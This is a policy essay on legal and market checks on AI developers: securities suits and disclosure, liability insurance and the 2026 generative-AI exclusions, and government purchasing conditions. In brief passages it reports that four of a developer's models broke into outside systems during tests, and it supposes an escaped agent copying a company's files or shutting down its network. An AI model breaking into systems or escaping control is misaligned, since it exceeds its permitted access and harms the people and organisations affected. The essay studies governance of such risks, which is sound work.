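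### Suits over exaggerated AI claims

Cornerstone Research counted 7 federal securities class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The 2024 cases made up about 7 per cent of that year's 225 securities class actions. Few had reached a final result by then. Historically, a little under half of all securities class actions are dismissed and nearly all the others settle. The median settlement in 2024 was about $14 million.

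| Case | Alleged exaggeration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | Two investment advisers claimed to use AI in ways they did not | Settled for $400,000 in total |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | A listed company said its software took restaurant orders without human help | Settled with no fine |
| Nate (SEC and Justice Department, 2025) | The founder said AI completed customers' purchases | Civil and criminal charges |
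| GigaCloud (private suit, 2025 ruling) | A furniture marketplace said it used AI in its logistics | Judge dismissed the Rule 10b-5 claim but let the Section 11 claim proceed |

GigaCloud's investors could base a claim about the registration statement on a description of the company's technology without showing that the company meant to deceive them. The same description could not support their fraud claim, because they had not alleged enough facts to suggest such intent.

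These cases are mostly about companies that made their AI sound better than it was. They protect investors, and perhaps customers who would otherwise buy a useless product, but they do little about AI that works well and is dangerous. A company can also avoid most of this liability by making more modest claims, without changing its product.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Much disclosure is close to boilerplate. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Their median length roughly doubled, to nearly 50,000 words, while the text became more repetitive and less specific. Companies have a reason to write this way, because a long list of warnings helps them defend optimistic forecasts in court.

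Even so, changes in the boilerplate can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its earlier ones and found that companies that changed their wording more tended to have worse returns afterwards. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors were comparing versions. Zinner's line-by-line comparison of Anthropic's drafts is therefore sensible, although this method detects changes in a company's situation and cannot show that disclosure caused them.

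The best evidence on how disclosure affects company behaviour comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared their mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Relative to the other mines, safety citations at the mines covered by the rule fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 1 per cent. The federal mine safety agency already published the same records online, so the improvement came from showing them to investors.

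That is an encouraging result for AI disclosure, but mine owners were reporting numbers that federal inspectors had recorded the same way at every mine, so investors could see which companies' mines were more dangerous. AI developers choose which incidents to describe and how to describe them. Anthropic's count of four models that broke into outside systems is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it ran or how a rival's models behaved in similar tests. It is also unclear what Anthropic will do differently after meeting its research threshold. Its policy calls for more monitoring of AI development and more security research, but the company told investors only that it was still evaluating the implications.

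### The internet boom and the 1995 reform

Congress made shareholder suits harder just before the internet boom. Technology companies had complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped, hoping for a quick settlement. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed over President Clinton's veto in December 1995, made four important changes:

- Investors had to present specific facts strongly suggesting intent before the case could proceed.
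- Courts generally paused discovery until they had ruled on a request to dismiss the case.
- Companies gained protection for forecasts that came with meaningful warnings, although not in an initial public offering.
- Defendants who had not knowingly broken the law usually had to pay only their own share of the damages.

Together, the first two changes require investors to have evidence of what managers knew before they can get discovery, which is how they would normally obtain that evidence. *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (Choi, Nelson and Pritchard, 2009) found that the law discouraged weak suits that would have settled for little. The law also seems to have discouraged some stronger suits, particularly where there was no hard evidence such as a company's admission that its accounts were wrong.

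In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and other western states read the new law more strictly than courts elsewhere, which made it harder for shareholders to sue. *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins, 2018) compared companies in those states with others and found that misstated accounts became more common after the ruling, which suggests that the threat of a suit had been keeping some companies honest.

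The 1995 law does not fully explain the frauds that followed. Many internet companies told the truth and still found buyers for their shares. Pets.com warned investors that it expected losses, sold them shares in February 2000 and announced its closure nine months later. Disclosure worked in that nobody hid the risk, but investors thought they could make money despite it.

Enron and WorldCom published false numbers, and the people who were supposed to check them had reasons not to look closely. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Banks published favourable research on companies whose business they wanted. *Understanding Enron* (Coffee, 2002) argues that auditors had less to fear from lawsuits by the late 1990s, partly because of the 1995 law and partly because the Supreme Court had stopped investors from suing those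 who merely helped a fraud. Auditors also had more to gain from selling consulting. The number of companies correcting their accounts rose from 92 in 1997 to 225 in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office.

Enron's investors eventually recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, but class-action lawyers did not expose many of the era's large frauds. An outside AI evaluator has a role somewhat like an auditor's, and the boom is a reason to ask who pays the evaluator and who can sue it. If a developer hid test results from both its evaluator and its investors, the investors would struggle to find enough facts to meet the 1995 pleading rules.

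### Arbitration, fewer reports and private money

In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a share offering because the company required investors to arbitrate their claims. The agency had discouraged mandatory arbitration clauses, and the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, dropped one from its offering in 2012 after the SEC objected. Combined with a ban on class actions, arbitration would end most small claims. In the example above, an investor with 100 shares lost $1,500, far less than it would cost to hire an economist to prove the loss.

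State law limits this change for now. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to leave at least one of the state's courts open to many shareholder claims. Lawyers generally read it as preventing mandatory arbitration of securities suits. Companies can reincorporate elsewhere, though, as SpaceX did in Texas in 2024.

President Trump also called in September 2025 for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and Atkins said that the SEC would propose giving them the choice. Supporters of the change think quarterly reports are expensive and make managers focus too much on short-term results. British evidence gives limited support to both sides. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that companies did not invest noticeably less when Britain required quarterly reports,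 or noticeably more when it stopped requiring them. Fewer than 10 per cent of companies had dropped the reports by the end of 2015.

An AI company's situation can change a lot in six months, however. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it had rented expensive computing capacity at short notice. A listed company reporting every six months could have waited until early 2027 to publish that loss. The determination about Anthropic's research threshold also took shape less than three months after the August risk report.

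Developers can avoid periodic reporting by staying private. Since 2012, a company has generally not had to start reporting until it has more than 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, not counting employees who received shares as pay. Private investors can also supply enormous sums. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering. Those investors could negotiate for information about the company's risks, but they had no duty to share it with anyone else.

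## Insurance as a check on AI companies

Like a large private investor, an insurer can ask a company for information that the public never sees. An investor may profit from a dangerous product that sells well, but an insurer collects an agreed premium and pays when the product hurts someone, so it has a reason to make its customers safer. Insurers can also protect themselves more simply by excluding AI from their policies, and in 2026 many American insurers prepared to do that.

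### How an insurer can regulate

Before selling a liability policy, an insurer asks about the applicant's business and may refuse cover. If it accepts, it can charge riskier companies more, require safeguards, send inspectors, and refuse to pay a claim when the company has broken the policy's terms. Refusing cover can be a serious sanction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that AI developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies. Insurers have also sometimes improved safety for everyone. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

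Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and how bad it is depends largely on how the insurer sets the price. Suppose a company's AI agent manages stock for warehouses, and its mistakes cost customers $2 million in an average year, all of which the company must repay. A safeguard that checks unusual orders would cost $0.3 million a year and cut the expected losses by $0.5 million. Leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit, the company's yearly bill would be:

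| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Risk-based premium | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |
| No insurance | $2.0 million on average | $1.8 million on average |

With a flat premium, the company skips a safeguard that is worth more than it costs. With a risk-based premium, it buys the safeguard if the insurer passes on at least $0.3 million of the $0.5 million saving. The insurer also has to know that the safeguard is in place and switched on. If checking this cost more than $0.2 million a year, it would use up the whole gain.

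The uninsured company buys the safeguard too, so risk-based insurance only restores an incentive that a solvent company already had. To make the company safer than it would have been without insurance, the insurer has to correct some other problem, such as the company being unable to pay for its accidents or not believing they would happen.

Petrol stations provide unusually good evidence that insurance pricing can reduce risk. In the 1990s, Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for old tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, mainly because owners closed or replaced the worst tanks. But it is much harder for an insurer to find out how likely an AI agent is to misuse a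 password than to look up a tank's age.

### Trout's conditions, applied to frontier AI

In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm when companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer is able and willing to make them take more. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies and insures AI agents, which gives Trout an interest in the result, but other organisations funded the research.

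Frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share, and when one pays for safety research, its rivals benefit too. One developer's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. The company that releases a powerful agent first may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout thinks these problems are worst for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish a company whose product fails them.

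An AI company's inability to pay for harm it causes matters less than one might expect. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. In mid-2025 it was less clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic could, but Anthropic has since raised four times that amount in its share offering.

Whether insurers would correct the carelessness depends on a longer list of conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

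| What helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, each worth inspecting closely | Met: only a handful of companies build the most capable models |
| Clear, stable and preferably strict liability | Not met: courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product |
| Losses that appear soon after the mistake | Partly met: a crash is obvious at once, but criminals might use a stolen model years later |
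| Risks that change slowly and involve little crime | Not met: models change within months, and criminals adapt |
| Possible losses too large for the insurer to wait and see | Met only if the policy covers catastrophes, which policies usually exclude |
| A specialist insurer, or one that its customers own | Not met for catastrophic risks |
| An insurer that keeps the benefit of its own safety work | Not met in a competitive market, where a rival can offer the newly safer customer a lower price |

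The condition about liability matters because an insurer can reduce its claims either by helping customers avoid accidents or by helping them avoid blame, for instance by having lawyers keep an investigation's findings out of court. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering the whole industry might even resist better safety practices, since courts compare a company with its peers and one company's higher standard could expose the others to claims. Strict liability makes blame harder to avoid, so preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

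Nuclear power meets most of the conditions. American Nuclear Insurers covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. But private insurers refused to cover nuclear plants at first, and agreed to only after the government intervened.

Trout expects the same reluctance over AI. Insurers suggested that a developer might find a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit, but probably little above $500 million. At 10 per cent, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. An insurer that aims to pay out half its premiums in claims would charge that much if it expected to pay the full limit once every 20 years.

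Trout therefore wants the law to make the leading developers carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer. If they did not set up a jointly owned insurer, the government would force existing insurers to form a pool. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes something similar, with the required cover rising as models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself.

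Either proposal would turn insurers into something close to a licensing authority. But compulsory insurance would require a new rule, and a government that is avoiding new AI rules is unlikely to adopt one. Trout acknowledges that insurers will not do much about catastrophic AI risk unless insurance is compulsory.

### The case that insurers cannot do the job

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the main argument on the other side in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which the Institute for Law & AI published as their opinion, not its own. They accept that insurers can probably model self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide, but doubt that insurers can do the same for chatbots, AI agents or biological attacks.

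Schwarcz and Wolff's most basic objection is that the data do not exist, because companies don't have to report most AI incidents. Insurers would also struggle to judge how safe a particular company is. Few employ people who could examine a model, and customers dislike intrusive inspections and can move to a less demanding insurer. Even a well-informed insurer might not know what to require, because experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. They therefore expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

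Catastrophes raise a separate problem, because insurance depends on losses that mostly happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If all the companies use the same model and any failure would hit them all at once, there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The expected cost is $10 million either way, but in the second case the insurer needs access to $1 billion to be sure of paying every claim.

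Some risks are uninsurable at any price. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital for everything they cover, including hurricanes, and losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed that. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks through punitive damages after near misses. Trout also considers the worst risks uninsurable, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would reduce them too. That depends on whether the smaller and larger catastrophes have the same causes.

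Trout concedes much of the argument about measurement but replies that crude prices are still useful. If an insurer charges more to a developer that operates on a larger scale or sells to hospitals, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly, even if the premium doesn't reward any particular safeguard. An insurer can also require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. The reply is fair, but it concerns how much AI a company deploys more than how carefully the company deploys it. A developer whose premium is based on revenue would, like the company with the flat premium, still skip the $0.3 million safeguard unless its insurer required it.

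### Boilers, directors and hackers

Insurers have faced a dangerous new technology before. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* blew up, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers looked for corrosion, cracked plates and jammed safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. By the 1890s, the engineers examined well over 100,000 boilers a year and condemned several hundred.

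The company counted defects and explosions carefully, but its figures don't show how many explosions its inspectors prevented. It turned away the worst boilers, so the ones it insured would have exploded less often even without inspection. Its national count of explosions rose from about 170 in 1880 to roughly 400 a year in the early 1900s, though industry was using many more boilers by then, so each one may have become safer. But inspection was voluntary, and an owner with a bad boiler could go without insurance. Massachusetts adopted compulsory boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and engineers published a national code a few years later. Many states then let insurers' engineers carry out the required inspections, which extended their work to boilers whose owners would otherwise have avoided inspection.

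Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for lawsuits against a company's managers, has a much poorer record. It funds many shareholder settlements, so insurers have a reason to discourage fraud. Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), interviewed people who sell, buy and handle these policies and found that insurers did very little to monitor companies after selling them cover. The managers who choose the policy are also the people it protects, and they don't want their insurer to supervise them. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud only if a court makes a final finding of it, so the insurer still pays when a case settles.

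Researchers have measured the effects of directors' and officers' insurance mostly in Canada, where companies had to disclose their cover. *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) found that companies with weaker governance paid more, so insurers could to some extent tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. But the price did not obviously make managers more careful. *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) found that share prices reacted worse to takeovers by companies with more cover. Moral hazard would explain this, though managers planning a risky takeover might also buy more insurance beforehand.

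Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with AI, and Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about what it shows. Early policies mostly covered stolen personal data, because state laws required companies to report these thefts, which gave insurers data. Insurers assessed applicants with long questionnaires that often missed whether a safeguard was set up properly. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry.

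For a few years this was very profitable. Insurers measure a line of business by its loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, and usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, the cyber loss ratio was only 32.4 per cent. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced large attacks well, but much of NotPetya's cost fell on other policies. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

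Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, then caught cyber insurers unprepared. Their loss ratio rose to about two thirds in 2020 and 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums and became stricter about requiring backups and multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. By the time Trout wrote, the loss ratio had returned to its earlier level.

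That recovery does not prove that customers became more secure. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so doubling every premium would cut it from 66 to 33 per cent even if claims stayed the same. The new requirements may well have helped, but the ratio alone cannot separate their effect from that of the price rises. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which few people foresaw, while Schwarcz and Wolff blame the difficulty of predicting attackers who change their methods. Under either explanation, insurers learned to protect their profits within a few years, but there is weaker evidence that they made customers safer.

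### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI accidents by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber", the hacking losses that fell on ordinary policies before insurers excluded them. Insurers worry about AI partly because it can repeat a mistake quickly. A faulty AI inspection camera on a production line could approve thousands of defective goods before anyone noticed, and each might lead to a claim.

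In January 2026, three standard exclusions became available for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each:

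| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises from generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work | A balcony collapses after a builder used AI to calculate its load |

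Insurers quickly sought permission to use generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, searched state records up to 31 July and found 4,078 filings of these exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

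These numbers are weak evidence of how many businesses have lost cover. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion in one state, and the same insurer may file in dozens of states. The insurer also decides which policies to attach the exclusion to. In July, a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms told Jergler he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said a broad exclusion could drive customers away, since almost every business now uses AI.

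CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but an insurer and its customer could reasonably disagree about whether the software that steers a robotaxi creates "responses."

The phrase "arising out of" may cause even more disputes. If a builder used AI for only one estimate, the insurer could still refuse a later claim that the estimate contributed to. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that executives at Marsh, a large insurance broker, consider it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Brokers earn their living by finding cover, so Marsh has a reason to oppose exclusions, but the difficulty is real. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, and an insurer normally has to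 prove that an exclusion applies. A business with no record of where it used AI might therefore find it easier to claim than one that kept careful logs, which discourages businesses from keeping the records needed to learn from accidents.

The ISO forms may matter less for frontier developers than their prominence suggests, because general liability policies mostly cover physical injury and damage to tangible property. If an escaped agent copied a company's files or shut down its network, the developer would more likely claim under its cyber or professional liability policy. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) describes AI risks as spread across several such kinds of policy. The ISO forms mainly affect the much larger number of businesses that use AI.

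### Policies that come with tests

Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies, but they had fewer alternatives when insurers excluded AI. Rosanes reports that no insurer in the admitted market, where state regulators review policies and prices, offered a substitute. Specialist insurers outside that market have begun to sell AI cover, particularly in Britain. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. The British insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, following its competitor Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

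Explicit cover tells customers what is insured, but it doesn't necessarily involve an inspection. Trout's employer combines the two. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, such as protecting passwords, confining the agent to a restricted environment and keeping humans in control. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), outside testers must also attack the agent every quarter. In August, Lovable became the first platform for AI coding agents to be certified. Its customers are insured through the Lloyd's of London market against the failures that the standard is supposed to prevent.

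This is close to the Hartford company's method, and the quarterly tests suit AI much better than a yearly questionnaire. Unlike most auditors, insurers also stand to lose money if the tests are poor. But a company that sells certificates needs its customers to pass, and the scheme is too new to have a meaningful record of claims. The scheme also covers ordinary failures of agents in business use, where Trout expects insurance to add least because customers are already watching. The catastrophes where Trout thinks insurers could do the most good remain largely uninsured.

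### What an exclusion does to incentives

An exclusion could make a company more careful, because the company then bears the loss itself. In the warehouse example, the company with a flat premium skipped the safeguard and the uninsured company bought it. An exclusion puts a company in the uninsured company's position. Removing silent AI cover also ends a hidden subsidy for careless use of AI. Such cover was worse than an ordinary flat premium in one respect, since many insurers had not considered AI when they set the price.

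This holds only if the company can pay. Suppose the warehouse company would go bankrupt and pay only half of its customers' losses. The safeguard would then save it $0.25 million a year and cost $0.3 million, so the company would not adopt it. The customers would also lose half of their compensation. A small builder or software firm may well be in this position, while Google is not. An injured person's lawyer may also decline to sue a small business that has no insurance, in which case the exclusion weakens tort law too.

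The company must also know about the exclusion. A business that renews its policy without reading the new form will take no extra care, and Rosanes warns that brokers may not have noticed the gaps either. Overconfident managers will not be more careful even if the company bears the loss, because they do not expect an accident.

Before the exclusions, most businesses had no insurer checking how they used AI, because their insurers had not thought about it. Exclusions also remove the chance that insurers would have started checking once claims arrived, as cyber insurers did after the ransomware losses. Marsh's chief executive said in October that there had been very few AI claims, so insurers stopped covering AI before they had much reason to learn how their customers used it.

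Exclusions are therefore likely to make large, well-informed companies somewhat more careful and to leave people harmed by small ones worse off. Exclusions may also pressure developers indirectly. A hospital that can no longer insure itself against an AI system's mistakes has a strong reason to ask the seller for test results, a certificate or a promise to cover the loss. Lovable is using its certificate to reassure this kind of buyer.

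## Conditions in government and corporate purchasing

A purchasing condition is a requirement that a seller must meet to win or keep a contract, as when a hospital asks an AI seller for a certificate before buying. It needs no new statute and can work before anyone is hurt, but it binds only companies that want the sale, and the buyer chooses its purpose. Since 2025 the US government has used its purchasing to demand politically neutral AI models, and in 2026 the Defense Department used purchasing to press Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use.

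### From a contract term to a penalty

The buyer puts the requirement in its request for bids. The seller certifies that it complies, and the buyer may ask for test results or send an auditor. A private buyer that finds a breach can withhold payment, cancel the contract or sue for its losses. The federal government can also bar the company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

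Lying about compliance can cost much more. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army, a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment owes:

3 × the government's loss + a penalty for each false claim

For example, an agency might pay $10 million, in 24 monthly invoices, for an AI tool that the seller certified had passed a security test. If the tool had actually failed, and the flaw made it worth only $6 million, the loss would be $4 million, which the law would triple to $12 million. Penalties of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per invoice would add $0.3 million to $0.7 million. The seller would be liable if it showed reckless disregard for the truth, but not if it made an honest mistake. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, although the Justice Department can ask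 a judge to dismiss their case.

The broken requirement must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a term essential in the contract is not enough to prove this. If officials knew about breaches and regularly paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the term didn't matter. An agency that stops enforcing its conditions can therefore weaken later lawsuits over them.

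False Claims Act enforcement has not declined as SEC enforcement has. The Justice Department reported a record of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for fiscal 2025, up from about $2.9 billion the year before. Most of the 2025 total concerned health care, and a few very large court judgments explain part of the increase.

### When everyone gets the safer version

A purchasing condition protects other customers only if the seller decides to make one version for everybody. That is the cheaper choice when:

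extra cost per unit × units sold to other customers < cost of keeping a separate version

A hypothetical carmaker sells a million cars a year, 20,000 of them to the government, which wants padded dashboards. Designing, building and stocking a special government model would cost $8 million a year. If the padding costs $5 a car, adding it to the other 980,000 cars costs $4.9 million, so every customer gets it. If the padding costs $40 a car, adding it to those cars costs $39.2 million, so the carmaker builds the special model instead.

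The seller must also want the business. Complying with the cheap padding costs the carmaker $5 million in total, so bidding is worthwhile only if it earns at least $250 on each government car before those costs. With the expensive padding, the total is $8.8 million and the minimum is $440 per car. A large buyer is therefore more likely to get the seller to comply.

A developer can cheaply give one customer's chatbot different instructions, filters or terms of use without changing anyone else's. Training a second frontier model is far more expensive, so a purchaser's condition on how a developer trains its models is more likely to affect the models the public uses than a condition on how it configures them.

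### Safety standards for government cars

Carmakers in the early 1960s saw little profit in safety. Ford had promoted a car with a package of safety features in 1956, but according to the Federal Highway Administration, the car sold poorly and the industry then dropped safety from its sales pitches.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) required the passenger vehicles that the federal government bought to meet safety standards. It imposed nothing on cars sold to anyone else. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, set the standards in the General Services Administration's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), dated 30 June. They covered 17 subjects:

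- For surviving a crash: seat belt anchorages, padded dashboards and visors, recessed instruments and controls, impact-absorbing steering assemblies, door latches and hinges, seat anchorages, and safety glass.
- For avoiding one: dual braking systems, tyres and wheel rims, windscreen wipers and washers, reduced glare, outside mirrors, reversing lights, hazard flashers, and a uniform order of gear positions.
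- Two others: bumper heights and exhaust emissions.

The standards took effect on 28 September 1966, but manufacturers had begun to comply much earlier. Padded dashboards and visors, outside mirrors, reversing lights, washers and two-speed wipers were standard on most American 1966 models, which went on sale in the autumn of 1965. The 1967 models added dual brakes and hazard flashers, and most had steering columns that absorbed some of the force of a crash.

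President Johnson signed the general safety law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966), on 9 September 1966, and its first standards applied to cars built from January 1968. The first group of changes therefore preceded the law by roughly a year. Manufacturers had also designed the 1967 models before the law passed, though by then they could expect it.

The government bought less than 1 per cent of the country's new cars, so its market share cannot explain why everyone got these features. Cost is a better explanation, because most of the features were cheap and running a separate assembly line for a few thousand cars was expensive. Manufacturers also had other reasons to act, since some states were requiring seat belts and senators questioned the companies about safety in July 1965. The purchasing law probably deserves only part of the credit, but it gave the industry a specific list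 and a deadline before Congress was ready to regulate every car.

The government also had limited bargaining power. Walberg (1968) reported that GSA was considering compact cars because the law capped what it could pay for a sedan at $1,500 and manufacturers were not bidding. GSA also seems to have stopped setting requirements ahead of the industry once general standards existed. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged it to "again undertake" advanced standards for government cars. PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102* shows that the 1964 requirement is still in federal law, though few people would now rely on it to make cars safer.

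General regulation could also protect the public in ways that a buyer's list could not. GSA's standards gave families no right to be told about safety defects, but the 1966 act made manufacturers notify purchasers of them, according to the University of Delaware Library.

### Cybersecurity promises that few suppliers kept

Defence contracts show how weak a condition can be when sellers assess their own compliance. Since the end of 2017, the Defense Department has required contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. Contractors later had to report a score, ranging from minus 203 to 110 for full compliance.

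Merrill Research surveyed 300 defence contractors in 2022 for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, and about 87 per cent had scores below 70. In CyberSheath's 2024 survey, only 4 per cent considered themselves fully ready for the department's planned certification scheme. CyberSheath profits from such findings, but contractors had little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142. The company corrected the figure almost a year later, after the government had served a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

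A contractor's security is harder for a buyer to see than a padded dashboard, so the Defense Department has increased its checks. In November 2025 it began adding the certification scheme to contracts, mostly with self-assessments at first, and it planned to require outside assessments for many contractors a year later. An administration that is cutting rules for industry can still have good reason to tighten its own purchasing terms.

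### Federal AI purchasing since 2025

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, replaced the Biden administration's memos on how agencies buy and use AI, as the Department of Energy (2026) explains in guidance to its own purchasing staff. The new memos kept more of the testing requirements than the administration's rhetoric might suggest:

| | Terms for federal AI |
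|---|---|
| Kept | Testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight where AI has serious effects on people |
| Dropped | Separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and let them opt out where practicable |
| Added in April 2025 | A preference for American AI |
| Added in December 2025 | Neutrality terms and a minimum set of documents for large language models |

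The agency is mostly responsible for testing and has to get the information it needs from the seller. The testing duties concern particular uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, and do not require a developer to show that its model can't help someone build a weapon.

The neutrality terms come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

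A seller must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. A developer that adapts its model to the EU's AI Act may therefore have to disclose those changes to an American agency.

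Some of the required documents help with safety, because model cards often describe dangers and test results. But the leading developers already publish model cards, and the December memo sets no score that a model must reach. In 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to ask sellers of generative AI for adversarial tests covering unsafe and deceptive outputs. The December memo mentions such tests only as optional evidence about bias.

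OMB also tells agencies to label the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment", which supports cancelling a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. The label could help a False Claims Act suit, but after *Escobar* it would not be enough on its own. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that a general promise of neutrality was false, since people disagree about which answers are partisan, but could much more easily prove that a statement about a bias test was false. The risk of triple damages might still make a developer cautious about training a model to avoid discriminatory answers, especially since the FTC has proposed treating some of that training as unlawful.

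The terms may not much affect the chatbots the public uses, because OMB lets agencies consider tools that customise a model for one customer. A developer could satisfy an agency with separate instructions and leave its consumer product unchanged.

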